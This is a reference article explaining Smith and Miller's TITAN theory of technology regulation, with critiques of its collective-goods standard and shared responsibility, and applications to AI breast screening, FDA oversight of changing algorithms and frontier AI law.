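# Marcus Smith and Seumas Miller's theory of technology, institutions and regulation

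## The theory and the approaches to regulation it builds on

The Theory of Institutional Technology Actors and Norms, or TITAN, is an account of how societies should regulate technology. Marcus Smith, a technology lawyer, and Seumas Miller, a philosopher, proposed it in *Technology, institutions and regulation* (2023), an article in the journal *AI & Society*. Their central claim is that regulation should make technology serve the goods that institutions such as hospitals and police services exist to provide, and should do so lawfully and ethically. The people who make, use or regulate a technology, or help to shape its rules, share responsibility for that outcome.

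Smith has a doctorate in law from the Australian National University and had already written books on DNA evidence, biometrics in policing and technology law. Miller has published on the philosophy of social institutions since well before TITAN, and has applied that work to cybersecurity, weapons research and the use of lethal force by police and soldiers. Two years before they introduced TITAN, they published a book together, *Biometric Identification, Law and Ethics* (2021), which explains at more length some of the ideas about joint action that TITAN relies on.

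*AI & Society* received the article on 10 May 2023, accepted it on 16 October and published it online on 28 November under the heading "Open Forum". The journal included it in a numbered issue in 2025 (volume 40, issue 2, pages 1007–1017), so some citations give 2023 and others 2025. The article is a conceptual argument and presents no new data. Smith and Miller close by saying that further work on specific questions will have to show the theory's value.

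### Three earlier theories

Smith and Miller build on three theories that legal scholars devised for the early internet. Those scholars opposed the view of David Johnson and David Post, who argued in 1996 that territorial states had no legitimate claim to govern cyberspace. One of Johnson and Post's reasons, as Black and Murray summarise it in *Regulating AI and Machine Learning* (2019), was that a state's laws would bind people elsewhere who had neither consented to them nor helped make them. If they were right, a government could do little about a foreign website that streamed films without a licence. The three theories offer different ways of dealing with such a site.

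Joel Reidenberg (1997), in *Lex Informatica*, argued that in networks "technological capabilities and system design choices impose rules on participants", and that policymakers should understand and encourage these rules. (Smith and Miller date the article to 1998; its volume of the *Texas Law Review* spans both years.) For the film site, the rule is a setting in an internet provider's equipment that stops a viewer's request from reaching the site, so nobody has to catch or prosecute the viewer. Reidenberg held that even users' preferences create local defaults, so a filter that a parent switches on at home is a rule too. Gosztonyi and Zanathy (2025), in *Az internet szabályozására vonatkozó korai elméletek* ("Early theories of internet regulation"), list among the advantages of Lex Informatica that it is self-enforcing and unaffected by national borders. A block by one country's providers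 is self-enforcing, but it doesn't affect viewers abroad. To apply across borders, the rule would have to be part of a technical standard that everyone adopts.

Grimmelmann (2005) named Reidenberg's article the most important precursor of Lawrence Lessig's more famous theory, set out in the book *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* and a companion article, *The Law of the Horse* (1999). Lessig identified four constraints on behaviour, which he called "modalities of regulation": law, social norms, markets and architecture. Architecture means the physical world as people find it, including what other people have built. In cyberspace it means code, both software and hardware. All four constraints apply to the film site. The operator faces a penalty under copyright law, and friends may think less of someone who uses the site. The market makes the site less tempting if a legal subscription is cheap,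 and a block, which is part of the architecture, prevents people from reaching it. The constraints also differ in timing, since a legal penalty follows the act, whereas a price or a block stops people when they try.

Lessig's point that law can work through the market, norms and code is useful to anyone designing regulation. In his example, a government that wants to reduce smoking can ban it, tax cigarettes to act on the market, pay for advertising to change the norm, or make manufacturers reduce the nicotine, which Lessig treats as the "code" of the cigarette. A statute ordering internet providers to block the film site is also law acting on code. Smith and Miller see why governments like this method, since most people lack the skill to get round a block and private companies often bear the cost of building it. They also repeat Lessig's warning that a government can often impose such a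 block without telling the public, and that voters cannot hold anyone to account if they do not know who is constraining them.

Andrew Murray, of the London School of Economics, objected that the individual in this model is too passive. Smith and Miller describe Lessig's individual as a dot on which the four modalities press. Murray's dots are active and form a network, and regulation is a dialogue with them. He calls this view network communitarianism and Lessig's view cyberpaternalism, and describes the difference as one between encouragement and constraint. A regulator who followed Murray would expect viewers of the film site to share ways around a block. Before choosing a measure, the regulator would find out what viewers, providers and film companies were likely to accept, and might make licensed films easier to get. Murray (2011), in *Nodes and gravity in virtual space*, separates the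 ability to control people from the effectiveness and legitimacy of the control, so a block can be easy to install and still be neither effective nor legitimate.

Murray also has four modalities of his own, which Selby (2007) lists in *Book Review* as hierarchy, competition, community and design. Design, the counterpart of Lessig's architecture, ranks below the others. Selby liked the book but thought Murray underrated well-organised interests, citing the power of VeriSign, which ran the ".com" registry, in its negotiations with ICANN, the body that administers domain names. Such power seems to me a real difficulty for any theory, including TITAN, that calls for several groups to shape rules together.

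### What Smith and Miller add

Smith and Miller think that cyberpaternalism and network communitarianism are compatible, at least after some revision. Lessig is right that regulation needs coercion, and Murray is right that coercion has limits. Their first revision is modest. They say that the market is only one human institution, and that schools, universities, religious institutions and institutions of democratic government ought "presumably" to be on Lessig's list too. A school shapes conduct through learning rather than through prices or penalties. In the case of the film site, it might teach pupils why copyright exists. It is doubtful that this calls for a new modality, because Lessig already allowed that people internalise norms before they act, and they do some of that at school.

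Smith and Miller have a stronger point about social engineering. They argue that regulators can reinforce fundamental norms such as trust or respect for privacy but cannot create them. On this view, an advertising campaign against film piracy would work only to the extent that viewers already had some respect for other people's work. Smith and Miller do not say how to distinguish reinforcing a norm from creating one. Lessig mentions that the old norm against selling blood has changed in many places, but his example does not show how much regulators contributed to the change.

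Smith and Miller's most important addition is a moral standard. They ask whether a technology helps institutions to provide their collective goods, meaning jointly produced goods that benefit large numbers of people, and whether it does so in an "effective, lawful and ethically sustainable manner". Earlier writers also cared about values. Lessig wrote in the introduction to *The Law of the Horse* that the choice among regulatory tools raises a question about values, and legitimacy is at the centre of Murray's theory. But their concerns are mostly about how a government regulates, such as whether it acts openly and whether people accept what it does. Under Smith and Miller's standard, before blocking the film site, a regulator would have to say what good the film industry provides, what good open public communication provides, and how the block would affect each.

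Smith and Miller also want a new theory because the existing ones "have focused on the internet and lack the flexibility" to cover the technologies now in use. This is roughly fair to Reidenberg, whose article is about information flows in networks, though Kaminski (2023) finds in it unifying principles for technology law in general. The criticism is hard to sustain against Lessig. He took his title from a judge, Frank Easterbrook, who told a conference in 1996 that there was no more a law of cyberspace than a law of the horse. Lessig replied that cyberspace teaches something about regulation everywhere. He introduces his four constraints with speed limits and with railway tracks that separate neighbourhoods before turning to cyberspace. Smith and Miller partly concede this when they write that regulators use these constraints in real-world as well as digital settings.

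Murray (2009), in *Symbiotic regulation*, offered a model of regulation specifically for cyberspace, but his 2007 book went back to the regulation of radio and film, and Selby praised it for linking the internet debate to the wider literature on regulation. By 2019 he was writing with Julia Black about AI. They compared the histories of several technologies and found that governments used to step in early where a technology needed a scarce or shared resource. Britain passed a statute on powered road vehicles in 1861, some twenty years before the first modern motor cars, because such vehicles shared the highway with horses and pedestrians. The telephone needed no such resource, and the United States regulated it only in 1910, 34 years after Alexander Graham Bell's patent.

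That article is strong evidence against Smith and Miller's complaint, and they do not cite it. It also shows where they do differ from Murray. Black and Murray want AI regulation to manage risks as well as ethical issues, while Smith and Miller begin with what a hospital or a police service is for.

### Institutions and joint action

Smith and Miller define an institution as an organisation or a system of organisations made up of roles that people fill. Each role has its tasks, some roles have authority over others, and conventions, social norms, regulations and laws govern the whole. One of their examples is a police forensic laboratory, with its head, scientists and assistants. They also use the term more broadly than usual, counting citizens who vote for a government and benefit from what it provides as elements of democratic institutions, and buyers as part of the market. This makes it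 easier to give users responsibilities, since they already count as part of the institution, but it blurs the difference between running an institution and depending on one.

The 2021 book gives the fuller account of how institutions act through people. Two or more people perform a joint action when each intentionally does something, correctly believing that the others will do their part and that together they will achieve an end that each of them has. This collective end belongs to each participant as an individual, not to a group mind, though each has it interdependently with the others.

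Smith and Miller illustrate this with a team investigating a murder. Some investigators interview suspects, others collect fingerprints, and forensic experts search an automated database and verify a match. They all do their jobs so that the team can identify and arrest the killer, and the arrest is their collective end. If the investigation also frightened a burglar out of the district, that would be a side effect rather than a collective end, because nobody aimed at it. Because solving a murder matters morally, the members also share what Smith and Miller call collective moral responsibility for the result.

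### The four groups and the electric car

TITAN sorts the people who matter to technology regulation into four groups. The producers are scientists, including engineers and information technology professionals, and technology companies. The scientists develop a technology and advise on what it can do, while the companies invest in it and bring it to market. The users are citizens, businesses and public agencies. Their purchases pay for further research, and citizens also vote for the governments that regulate the technology. Smith and Miller also count people as users when somebody else applies a technology to them, such as a passer-by whose face a police camera scans.

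The third group, government regulators, consists of legislators, regulatory bodies and public policymakers, who make the rules and put them into effect. Smith and Miller call the fourth group normative policy shapers. It includes ethicists, professional standards bodies and legal professionals. Ethicists analyse which options are defensible and what ethical limits apply. Lawyers advise governments, companies and individuals, while judges interpret the law and resolve disputes. The grouping is odd because a judge's ruling binds the parties, unlike an ethicist's advice. The groups can also overlap. A public agency that buys software, for example, is a user and may also be a regulator.

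Smith and Miller use the electric car to show how the groups depend on one another. They suppose that electric cars are efficient and ethically sustainable, can meet demand on a large scale and would radically reduce pollution. The manufacturer needs scientists and engineers, including those whose research made batteries smaller and increased their capacity. It also needs other companies to supply components, and mining companies to supply iron, lithium, nickel and cobalt. Governments build the roads, and they test and register the cars. An unregistered car is of little use to a buyer, so the company cannot profit from it.

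Everyone in this chain also has responsibilities. Drivers get cheaper and cleaner transport, but they have to consider what others can learn about them from the car's location data and how safe its autonomous systems are. The company must obey privacy law and not exploit personal data unreasonably. Its computer scientists are responsible for systems that keep the data secure and the user safe. Governments have to legislate together, because a manufacturer with headquarters in the United States may sell cars in countries with many different legal systems.

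This shows that the groups need one another, but not that they act jointly in the sense illustrated by the murder investigation. A company that mines cobalt may care only about the price of cobalt, and it contributes to clean transport without having that as its end. Smith and Miller's example also leaves out the fourth group, lawyers and ethicists. They come in shortly afterwards, when Smith and Miller turn to autonomous electric cars and say that legislators, regulators and "(ideally)" normative policy shapers devise the safety rules.

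## Collective goods as the standard for regulation

Smith and Miller's standard requires a regulator to know what a hospital or a film industry is for. They take their answer from a theory that Miller had been working on for twenty years. In *Institutions, Collective Goods and Moral Rights*, Miller (2003) argued that the defining purpose of social institutions is to provide collective goods, and that the people who take part in them have moral rights to those goods. He then applied the theory to governments, universities, police organisations and business corporations in his book *The Moral Foundations of Social Institutions* (Miller, 2009).

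Miller calls the theory teleological because it explains institutions by their ends. The staff of a hospital act jointly for their patients' health. Because health is a good that patients need, this end gives the staff moral duties as well as tasks. The staff need not always have the end in mind, since Miller allows a collective end to be implicit in what people do, or dormant for a time.

By contrast, the American philosopher John Searle holds that people create institutional rights and duties by collectively accepting rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C". A piece of paper counts as a twenty-dollar bill because people accept it as one. In the same way, a person counts as an orthopaedic surgeon, with a right to operate and charge a fee and a duty not to attempt brain surgery. Searle compares such roles to chess pieces, which are defined entirely by the rules of chess. Miller replies,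 in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions*, that a surgeon is more like a driver. Cutting and stitching bodies does not depend on rules about surgeons, and a skilled surgeon who transplants hearts where the law forbids it is still doing a surgeon's work. For Miller, the right to perform transplants rests largely on patients' need for new hearts.

The example supports a claim about surgery more than one about surgeons' rights, because Searle could agree that surgery came first and still hold that the right to practise it and charge for it comes from acceptance. Miller has a better point about what justifies the right. When everybody accepts a rule, such as a ban on transplants, their acceptance gives a regulator no reason to change it, but patients' needs do.

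### What counts as a collective good

Smith and Miller's definition of a collective good covers what people jointly maintain as well as what they jointly produce. Technology easily meets this condition because many people help design and make it. Smith and Miller set no minimum number of people who must benefit. The good can be as general as better communication or as specific as phone calls kept private by end-to-end encryption.

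It must also be good in fact. People may want something, or believe that it benefits them, and be wrong.

The remaining condition is that those who produce the good have a joint right to it, or at least to some reward for their work. Miller (2015), in *Joint Political Rights and Obligations*, illustrates a joint right with three people who write a book together. Each has a right to appear as an author, but only along with the other two, and nobody else has that right. It belongs to the individuals, not to the group as such. Users may also have a joint right if they already had a moral claim to the good, as they do to clean water. Otherwise Smith and Miller expect them to pay. A regulator could hardly use this condition to identify collective goods, because the producers' right seems to follow from their having made something valuable together.

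Collective goods differ from what economists call public goods, which are non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves as much for everyone else, and non-excludable, meaning that it is difficult or costly to keep anyone from using them. Security in a well-ordered country is both a public good and a collective good. A city's housing supply is a collective good but not a public one, since a family that moves into a flat keeps other families out. Miller also treats a shared pasture as a collective good, although every cow leaves less grass for the rest.

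Housing also shows how loosely Smith and Miller use "jointly produced". Like the cobalt miner in the electric-car example, a builder need not share the larger end and may want only to sell one block of flats.

Smith and Miller use the example of cyber weapons to distinguish goods from what people desire. An attacker may want to destroy a country's critical infrastructure and succeed, but the destruction is not a good. The example rules out this outcome as a good, but it does not rule out all uses of cyber weapons. A government might use a similar weapon to stop an attack on a hospital network, and Smith and Miller list security as a collective good.

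Cryptocurrency illustrates a different mistake. Some people believed that it widened access to markets and could bring lucrative returns, but it proved ruinous for many. Those investors rightly thought that a secure income is good, but they were wrong about the facts. Smith and Miller cite Michael Lewis's *The Big Short* here, but that 2010 book is about the collapse of the American mortgage market and is not evidence about cryptocurrency. Although many investors lost money, the technology might still benefit others, so a regulator would have to investigate its uses one by one.

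The hardest case is the atmosphere, which is close to a textbook public good. Smith and Miller deny that it is a collective good because "we did not produce it", but their definition also covers goods that people maintain. *Climate Change and Free Riding* (Vanderheiden 2016) treats a stable climate as a common resource whose maintenance is a burden, and argues that fairness can require those who enjoy it to bear their share. Much of that maintenance consists of refraining from emissions, but this need not disqualify it, since Smith and Miller count omissions among the contributions that keep roads safe.

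What Smith and Miller say about water supports the same conclusion. Nobody made the world's water, yet they give clean water as an example of a good to which its users may have a joint right. Miller lists clean air beside clean water among the things people have a right to simply as human beings. If treating water makes clean water a collective good, controlling emissions should do the same for clean air. On the most sensible reading, breathable air and a stable climate are collective goods wherever people act together to preserve them, though the atmosphere as such is not. Smith and Miller need this reading because their case for electric cars depends partly on reducing pollution and preventing disastrous climate change.

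### The argument for the standard

Smith and Miller do not number their premises, but their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Institutions exist to provide collective goods.
2. Technology is embedded in institutions and partly constitutes them.
3. Technology can therefore advance those goods or undermine them.
4. Regulation is a necessary means of ensuring that technology advances them.

Their conclusion is the standard itself, that technology should serve the institution's good effectively, lawfully and in an ethically sustainable way.

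Once a hospital's staff rely on electronic patient records, the records are part of how the hospital works. They help doctors avoid drugs a patient is allergic to, but they can also fail during an emergency or expose thousands of medical histories. A regulator would therefore ask how the system affects patients' health and whether it respects their privacy. Smith and Miller apply the same test to the regulation itself, so a rule that protected the records but kept doctors from reading them in time would fail.

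The argument works only if "exist to" means "ought to". A regulator could not work out what to require of institutions from a description of what they happen to do. Alexa Forrester, reviewing Miller's *The Moral Foundations of Social Institutions* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, explains that Miller means the ends of institutions ought to be collective goods or to serve them.

Even so, the premises support only one part of the conclusion, the demand that technology be effective. The demands that it be lawful and ethically sustainable come from a separate commitment to individual rights. Smith and Miller add that law ought to reflect basic ethical principles such as autonomy and privacy, so compliance with a bad law would not be enough. They do not define "ethically sustainable".

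### Rights and public communication

Smith and Miller illustrate the limits on pursuing a collective good with the example of public communication, which companies such as Meta and TikTok now provide on a vast scale. They want technology to make such communication easier without unacceptably infringing privacy or weakening the norm of telling the truth.

Disinformation damages the collective good of public communication, which people use partly to find out what is true. If nearly everyone stopped telling the truth and trusting others, effective public communication would cease. A platform that spreads falsehoods faster therefore does not provide more of this good, even if it carries more messages. Smith and Miller think regulators may have to redesign the institutions as well as regulate them. Miller had already argued in his book that media organisations fall short of their duties when they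 mainly entertain people and make money.

Privacy also limits the pursuit of the good. Suppose a government required every user to post under a verified legal name. This might reduce disinformation and so improve public communication, but it would expose people who had good reasons to stay anonymous. The right to privacy counts against the measure even if it works, though it is not always decisive. Smith and Miller write of "unacceptably" infringing privacy, which implies that some infringements are acceptable. They describe a trade-off between individual rights and collective goods but don't say how to make it.

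Many collective goods consist of fulfilled rights, which complicates the trade-off. Miller's example is a system of property. To be morally acceptable, it must reward producers, but it must also protect consumers from harm and ensure that needy people can afford what they have a right to. An institution might meet one person's needs by limiting another's property rights.

### Objections to institutional purposes

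No critic appears to have published a response to TITAN itself. The philosophers named below criticise Miller's earlier theory or propose accounts that conflict with it. Their objections are relevant to TITAN because it adopts Miller's premise that institutions exist to provide collective goods. Objections without a named critic are this reference's own.

Miller's account assumes that some moral rights come before institutions and help to explain what institutions are for. Searle argues that the idea of a right, including a human right, makes no sense outside an institutional setting. If so, Miller has the order backwards. Miller's best reply is to distinguish rights that rest on what human beings are, such as the rights to life, to clean air and not to suffer torture, from rights that presuppose institutions, such as the rights to vote, to have a fair trial and to hold a paid job. A person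 alone in a wilderness would still need air. Miller can therefore concede Searle's point about many rights and still have enough natural rights to explain why people need hospitals. TITAN complicates this reply by claiming that people in modern societies have a prior moral right to internet access. Nobody could have had such a right before networks existed, so it needs a basis in something older, such as the need to communicate.

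Another objection is that many people in institutions do not share the institution's end. Shapiro (2014), in *Massively Shared Agency*, points out that large enterprises usually include alienated participants, who are not committed to the common goal but must still be able to work together. Hindriks and Guala (2019), in *The functions of institutions*, make a similar point against Miller, who holds that the collective end of a university is to acquire and spread knowledge. But its academics may care only about publications or prestige, and other staff may regard the university as just another job. What people aim at is an empirical matter, and Hindriks and Guala see no reason to attribute a hidden commitment to knowledge to all of them.

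Miller's idea of implicit ends is a weak answer to this, since it risks attributing the right end to people whatever they do. Michael Bratman's rival theory (2022) suggests a better one. It divides those who follow an institution's rules into a kernel, who intend that the others follow them too, and a penumbra, who comply for other reasons, such as fear of sanctions. Miller could likewise say that only a core of doctors and managers needs to have patients' health as an end, while others work for their wages.

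He could also fall back on the normative claim that a hospital ought to serve patients' health whether or not its staff care about it. This is enough for TITAN, since a regulator needs to know what the hospital should achieve and not what each porter wants. But Miller says that collective ends belong to individuals. If hardly anyone at the hospital has the end, then patients' needs give the hospital its purpose, and joint action no longer explains that purpose.

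Technology companies raise a further difficulty. Miller holds that profit is only a corporation's immediate end and that it ought to serve collective goods. Forrester thinks this is a good answer to people who defend free markets as efficient, since one can check whether markets deliver the goods. It does not answer those who think free markets are more just even when they deliver less. They believe that contributing to a collective good is often admirable but not obligatory, and that forcing people to do so is unjust. Forrester finds no argument against this position in Miller's book. Smith and Miller could reply that stopping a company from damaging public communication does not force it to provide any. That reply would justify rules against harmful technology, but they go further, saying that technology "must be in the service of" collective benefits. A harmless but useless gadget would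 fail that test, and they give no reason why it should have to pass.

### Objections about technology and regulation

The definition of a collective good may also be too wide to guide anyone. Smith and Miller call it "somewhat expansive". The goods they say technology companies provide include products that make personal tasks easier and add to people's enjoyment of life, so a popular video game would seem to qualify. If almost everything that sells well and does its buyers some good is a collective good, the standard excludes very little.

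The best reply is that regulators should start from the institution. Asking whether patient records help a hospital to treat people is much more precise than asking whether they do some good. This works where a technology enters an institution with a settled purpose, but less well for cryptocurrency, which its makers did not design to serve an existing bank or exchange. Smith and Miller say that the first question about any new technology is what benefit it brings to society, but without an established institution, regulators would have to use the wide definition again to answer it.

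The same technology can also advance one collective good and undermine another. End-to-end encryption protects private calls, which Smith and Miller count as a specific collective good, but it also makes it harder for the police to read criminals' messages, and security is a collective good too. Smith and Miller say that a legislature must be convinced that a good is not outweighed by the harm that may come with it, but they give no method for weighing the two. Miller's theory makes such a method hard to supply, because he thinks that there are many kinds of collective goods and that no single value captures them all.

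He does assign such conflicts to government, which he calls a "meta-institution" in the 2015 article because its purposes include coordinating the other institutions so that each provides its own good. A parliament would therefore have to consider the police and the telephone users together. This division of labour is reasonable, but it gives the parliament no standard for deciding how much privacy to give up for more security.

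The claim that regulation is necessary may also look too strong, since the telephone presumably did people some good in the decades before the United States regulated it. Smith and Miller can answer that they use "regulation" broadly, to include judicial oversight, policies and standards as well as statutes. Courts and the general law of contract and property already applied to telephone companies. On this reading the claim is plausible, but it does not support new rules for a particular technology unless a regulator also shows that existing law is inadequate.

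### Deciding what is good

The most serious objection is that somebody must decide what is objectively good. Hindriks and Guala call Miller's theory "moralized" because it treats joint moral rights as the correct standard for judging institutions. They prefer to separate why an institution persists, which they explain by the benefits of cooperation, from which values people think it should serve. They take no side on the second question, so anarchists and totalitarians could both use their framework. They add that some questions about institutions are hardly moral, such as how to schedule school holidays to avoid traffic jams.

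TITAN can deal with the holidays, since it covers whether an arrangement is effective as well as ethical. Neutrality also makes a framework less useful to a regulator. If a totalitarian government could use a framework to improve its censorship, a regulator can't use that framework to decide whether to permit the censorship. Smith and Miller want to give regulators moral direction, so they have to say that some ends are better than others.

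This leaves the question of who has the authority to decide what purposes an institution serves. In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) holds that humans must decide this for institutions made up of AI agents, and that those who decide must be accountable to the people affected. Smith and Miller give ethicists the task of analysing the goods that define an institution, but leave lawmaking to elected governments. Miller's 2015 article offers a justification for this, which is that taking part in politics is itself a collective good, and that a government is made legitimate when people exercise their joint right to take part.

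But a legitimate government can still be mistaken. Smith and Miller say its policies should both reflect the voters' mandate and embody ethical principles, but they don't say what should happen when the two conflict. If goods are objective, voters can be wrong about them, just as the cryptocurrency investors were wrong about their returns. A legislature may then have the authority to approve a technology that fails Smith and Miller's standard.

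## Shared responsibility and the regulation of AI

If a legislature approves a technology that fails the standard, Smith and Miller would not hold the legislature alone responsible. TITAN's other main idea is collective moral responsibility, which the members of a group hold jointly for a morally significant joint action or joint failure to act. The article relies on this idea without fully explaining it, so the details here come from the 2021 book.

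### How individuals share responsibility

In the book, Smith and Miller distinguish moral responsibility from causal, natural and institutional responsibility. Suppose a careful fingerprint expert follows every procedure but reports a false match, because an earlier mistake in handling the evidence left him with the wrong sample, and the police arrest an innocent person. The expert is causally responsible for the arrest, since he helped to bring it about, but not morally responsible. When he makes a cup of coffee, he has natural responsibility, because he acts intentionally and under his own control, but the action has no moral significance. Institutional responsibility, which includes legal responsibility, depends on rules and roles. An investigator who breaks a promise to a suspect may be morally responsible even if no law or rule forbade it.

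Moral responsibility typically requires that a person caused something and intended good or harm, or at least knew that good or harm might well result. When people act jointly, Smith and Miller assign this responsibility to each of them. In the murder investigation, an expert who collects fingerprints is individually responsible for collecting them and jointly responsible with her colleagues for the arrest.

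Each person's share of the responsibility may be full or partial. Suppose the forensic team finds the suspect's fingerprints at several connected scenes and on threatening letters. No single set is enough to convict him, and the prosecution could do without any single set, but each strengthens the case. Here each expert has partial responsibility for the conviction. In a contrasting example, six men each stab a seventh man once, intending to kill him. Each knows that his own stab will only wound, and that four wounds are needed to kill. No single stab is necessary or sufficient for the death, yet each man is fully responsible for the murder, jointly with the other five.

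Few people would hold each attacker responsible for only a sixth of a murder. But causation can't explain why each attacker bears full responsibility and each forensic expert only partial responsibility, because no single contribution is necessary or sufficient in either case. Smith and Miller say that responsibility is likely to be partial in large joint actions, where each contribution is often small and each person's commitment weak. They think it is almost always partial in joint epistemic action, their term for joint work that produces knowledge. These are generalisations, not a rule for dividing responsibility, but they apply to AI because the article classifies its development as joint epistemic action.

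In *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025) offer a more exact test of who counts as a cause. Under their "NESS" condition, a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set. Each stab counts as a cause because it and three others would kill the victim, but those three alone would not. The test identifies people who may be morally responsible, but not how much responsibility each bears.

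### From teams to organisations

The article extends this account to whole organisations with the example of a cybersecurity department that has three teams. The threat intelligence team gathers information about attacks and warns the others, the incident response team acts against an attack in progress, and the engineering team patches the defect the attackers are exploiting. The members of each team perform a joint action with its own collective end, which is to supply the intelligence, respond to the attack or remove the defect.

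The three joint actions together make up a larger one, whose collective end is to limit the damage from the attack. At this second level, Smith and Miller treat each team's work as if it were one person's contribution. They assume that the three contributions are each necessary and jointly sufficient, though they admit in a footnote that in most organisations only some vaguely bounded set of actions is necessary. This layered structure lets them hold people responsible for what an organisation does without supposing that the organisation itself has a mind.

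An analyst who writes threat reports only to please her manager isn't a genuine participant in this larger joint action, just as the cobalt miner isn't a genuine participant in providing clean transport. She is still responsible for her reports. The book also allows that subordinates may bear less responsibility than managers.

The electric-car example already made it doubtful that TITAN's four groups act jointly, so the layers may not extend beyond a single organisation. Smith and Miller say that keeping roads safe as autonomous cars arrive is "a collective responsibility or, perhaps, a set of interconnected collective responsibilities". A set is more plausible, but if the responsibilities are separate, somebody has to check that they fit together and leave no gaps.

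### AI in breast screening

The article's main example of AI is medical diagnosis. Smith and Miller cite a 2017 study in which a system outperformed 11 pathologists at diagnosing the spread of breast cancer, and a 2020 study in which another outperformed six radiologists at reading mammograms. They also describe a skin-lesion system that was more likely to diagnose cancer when a photograph included a ruler, because rulers had often appeared beside cancers in its training images. Such systems may also overlook a patient's history or physical examination, so Smith and Miller call human oversight crucial.

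The 2017 and 2020 studies compared machines with doctors. Under TITAN, a regulator needs to know whether a screening programme protects women's health better with AI than without it. A Swedish trial, MASAI, has since provided much stronger evidence on this. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read every examination. In the other group, the AI system scored each examination from 1 to 10, and two radiologists read those that scored 10 while one read the rest. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) reports that screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 without it, and reduced the reading workload by 44%.

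Those gains would mean less if more cancers had been missed at screening and surfaced later. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last one. They found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to tolerate an increase of up to 20%, and the whole confidence interval lies below that limit. This shows that AI was not appreciably worse on this measure, but does not show that it was better. Screening with AI found a larger share of the cancers (80.5% against 73.8%), and in both groups screening correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

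The trial did not measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer. Its results also may not hold everywhere. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies from 2015 to 2025, put the average accuracy of AI working alone at 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But a new programme could plausibly get anything from 0.73 to 0.96, so the review recommends that each programme validate a system locally.

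In November 2026, researchers in England began a larger trial involving nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). At least one radiologist will still read every image. Zhang (2026), in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* ("Britain launches large-scale trial of AI-assisted breast cancer screening"), reports that the National Health Service will change its practice only if AI proves as safe and effective as the current method. Under TITAN, a public agency should apply a similar test.

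Human oversight is less dependable than the article implies. Sánchez describes studies in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI was wrong, and in which even doctors trained in AI followed its bad advice. In another study, after doctors got used to AI in colonoscopies, their rate of detecting growths without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. These were single studies or had weak designs, so the size of the problem is uncertain. Still, a hospital that keeps a doctor in charge also has to check how well that doctor works with the system.

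### Liability and systems that change

According to Smith and Miller, if AI screening misses a cancer, legal liability could fall on the hospital or other body that introduced the system, the company that designed the algorithm, or both. Liability would depend on whether they had met the accepted standards of their profession or field. A hospital might be at fault for skipping local validation, and a company for training its system on misleading images like those with the rulers.

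Often nobody can tell how the algorithm reached its conclusion, which is known as the black-box problem. A court may therefore be unable to establish whether an error came from the training data, a poor image or a radiologist who trusted a low score. Shared liability doesn't solve this, since the court still has to divide the blame. Strict liability would make the company pay without proof of fault, though the patient would still have to show that the system caused the harm. Smith and Miller don't discuss that option, but they recommend quality standards for algorithms. Standards would help because a court can check whether a company tested its system properly even if nobody can explain a particular output.

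An AI system may also change after regulators approve it. A medicine works in much the same way from year to year, but an algorithm may learn from new data. Even if it doesn't, its maker will release new versions. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a mammography system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, and the older one to 87.1%. For interval cancers the figures were almost the same, at 44.5% and 45.0%. The MASAI trial used the older version's score to decide which examinations a second radiologist read. The newer version looks better, but a hospital that installs it can't assume it will get exactly the same results as the trial.

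Smith and Miller point to an FDA proposal to regulate such systems throughout their life cycle. They date it to 2020, though the agency first published it for discussion in April 2019. The FDA published an action plan in January 2021, and in December 2022 Congress put a central part of the proposal into law. A manufacturer can now submit a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they bring. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The agency issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024. The plans give producers a continuing responsibility, as TITAN recommends, but they cannot prevent changes in how a hospital uses a system, such as radiologists coming to rely on it too much.

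### General-purpose AI and frontier law

Smith and Miller give the four groups more specific tasks for AI. Scientists should provide evidence about the costs and benefits of their algorithms. Companies are responsible for the products they develop, and should get incentives to move to technologies that benefit society. Users should elect governments that regulate AI effectively, and ethicists and lawyers should explain to scientists and companies why regulation matters.

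In breast screening these tasks are fairly definite because everybody agrees what screening is for. A general-purpose model like the ones behind ChatGPT doesn't belong to an institution with an agreed purpose like this. It may help a doctor with a diagnosis, a pupil with an essay and a fraudster with a letter. Smith and Miller mention ChatGPT as an example of AI but don't say which institution's good it should serve.

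They could judge the model separately in each institution that uses it. This makes sense because a capable model does not always help its users. In a trial that Sánchez describes, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74%, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 92%. A hospital therefore has to find out whether its own doctors do better with the model.

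But this approach comes too late to affect decisions the developer has already made. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) criticize the European Union's AI Act on these grounds, because it classifies systems mainly by their use. A hospital can test a model or refuse to buy it, but it can't change how the developer trained it. The developer's scientists may not have patients' health as an end, so they don't share responsibility for it as hospital staff do. It makes more sense to hold them jointly responsible for a wider good, such as security, which all institutions need and a powerful model could endanger.

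Frontier AI laws, which cover the most powerful general-purpose models, address that danger. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a weapon that could kill more than 50 people. All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and must normally report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

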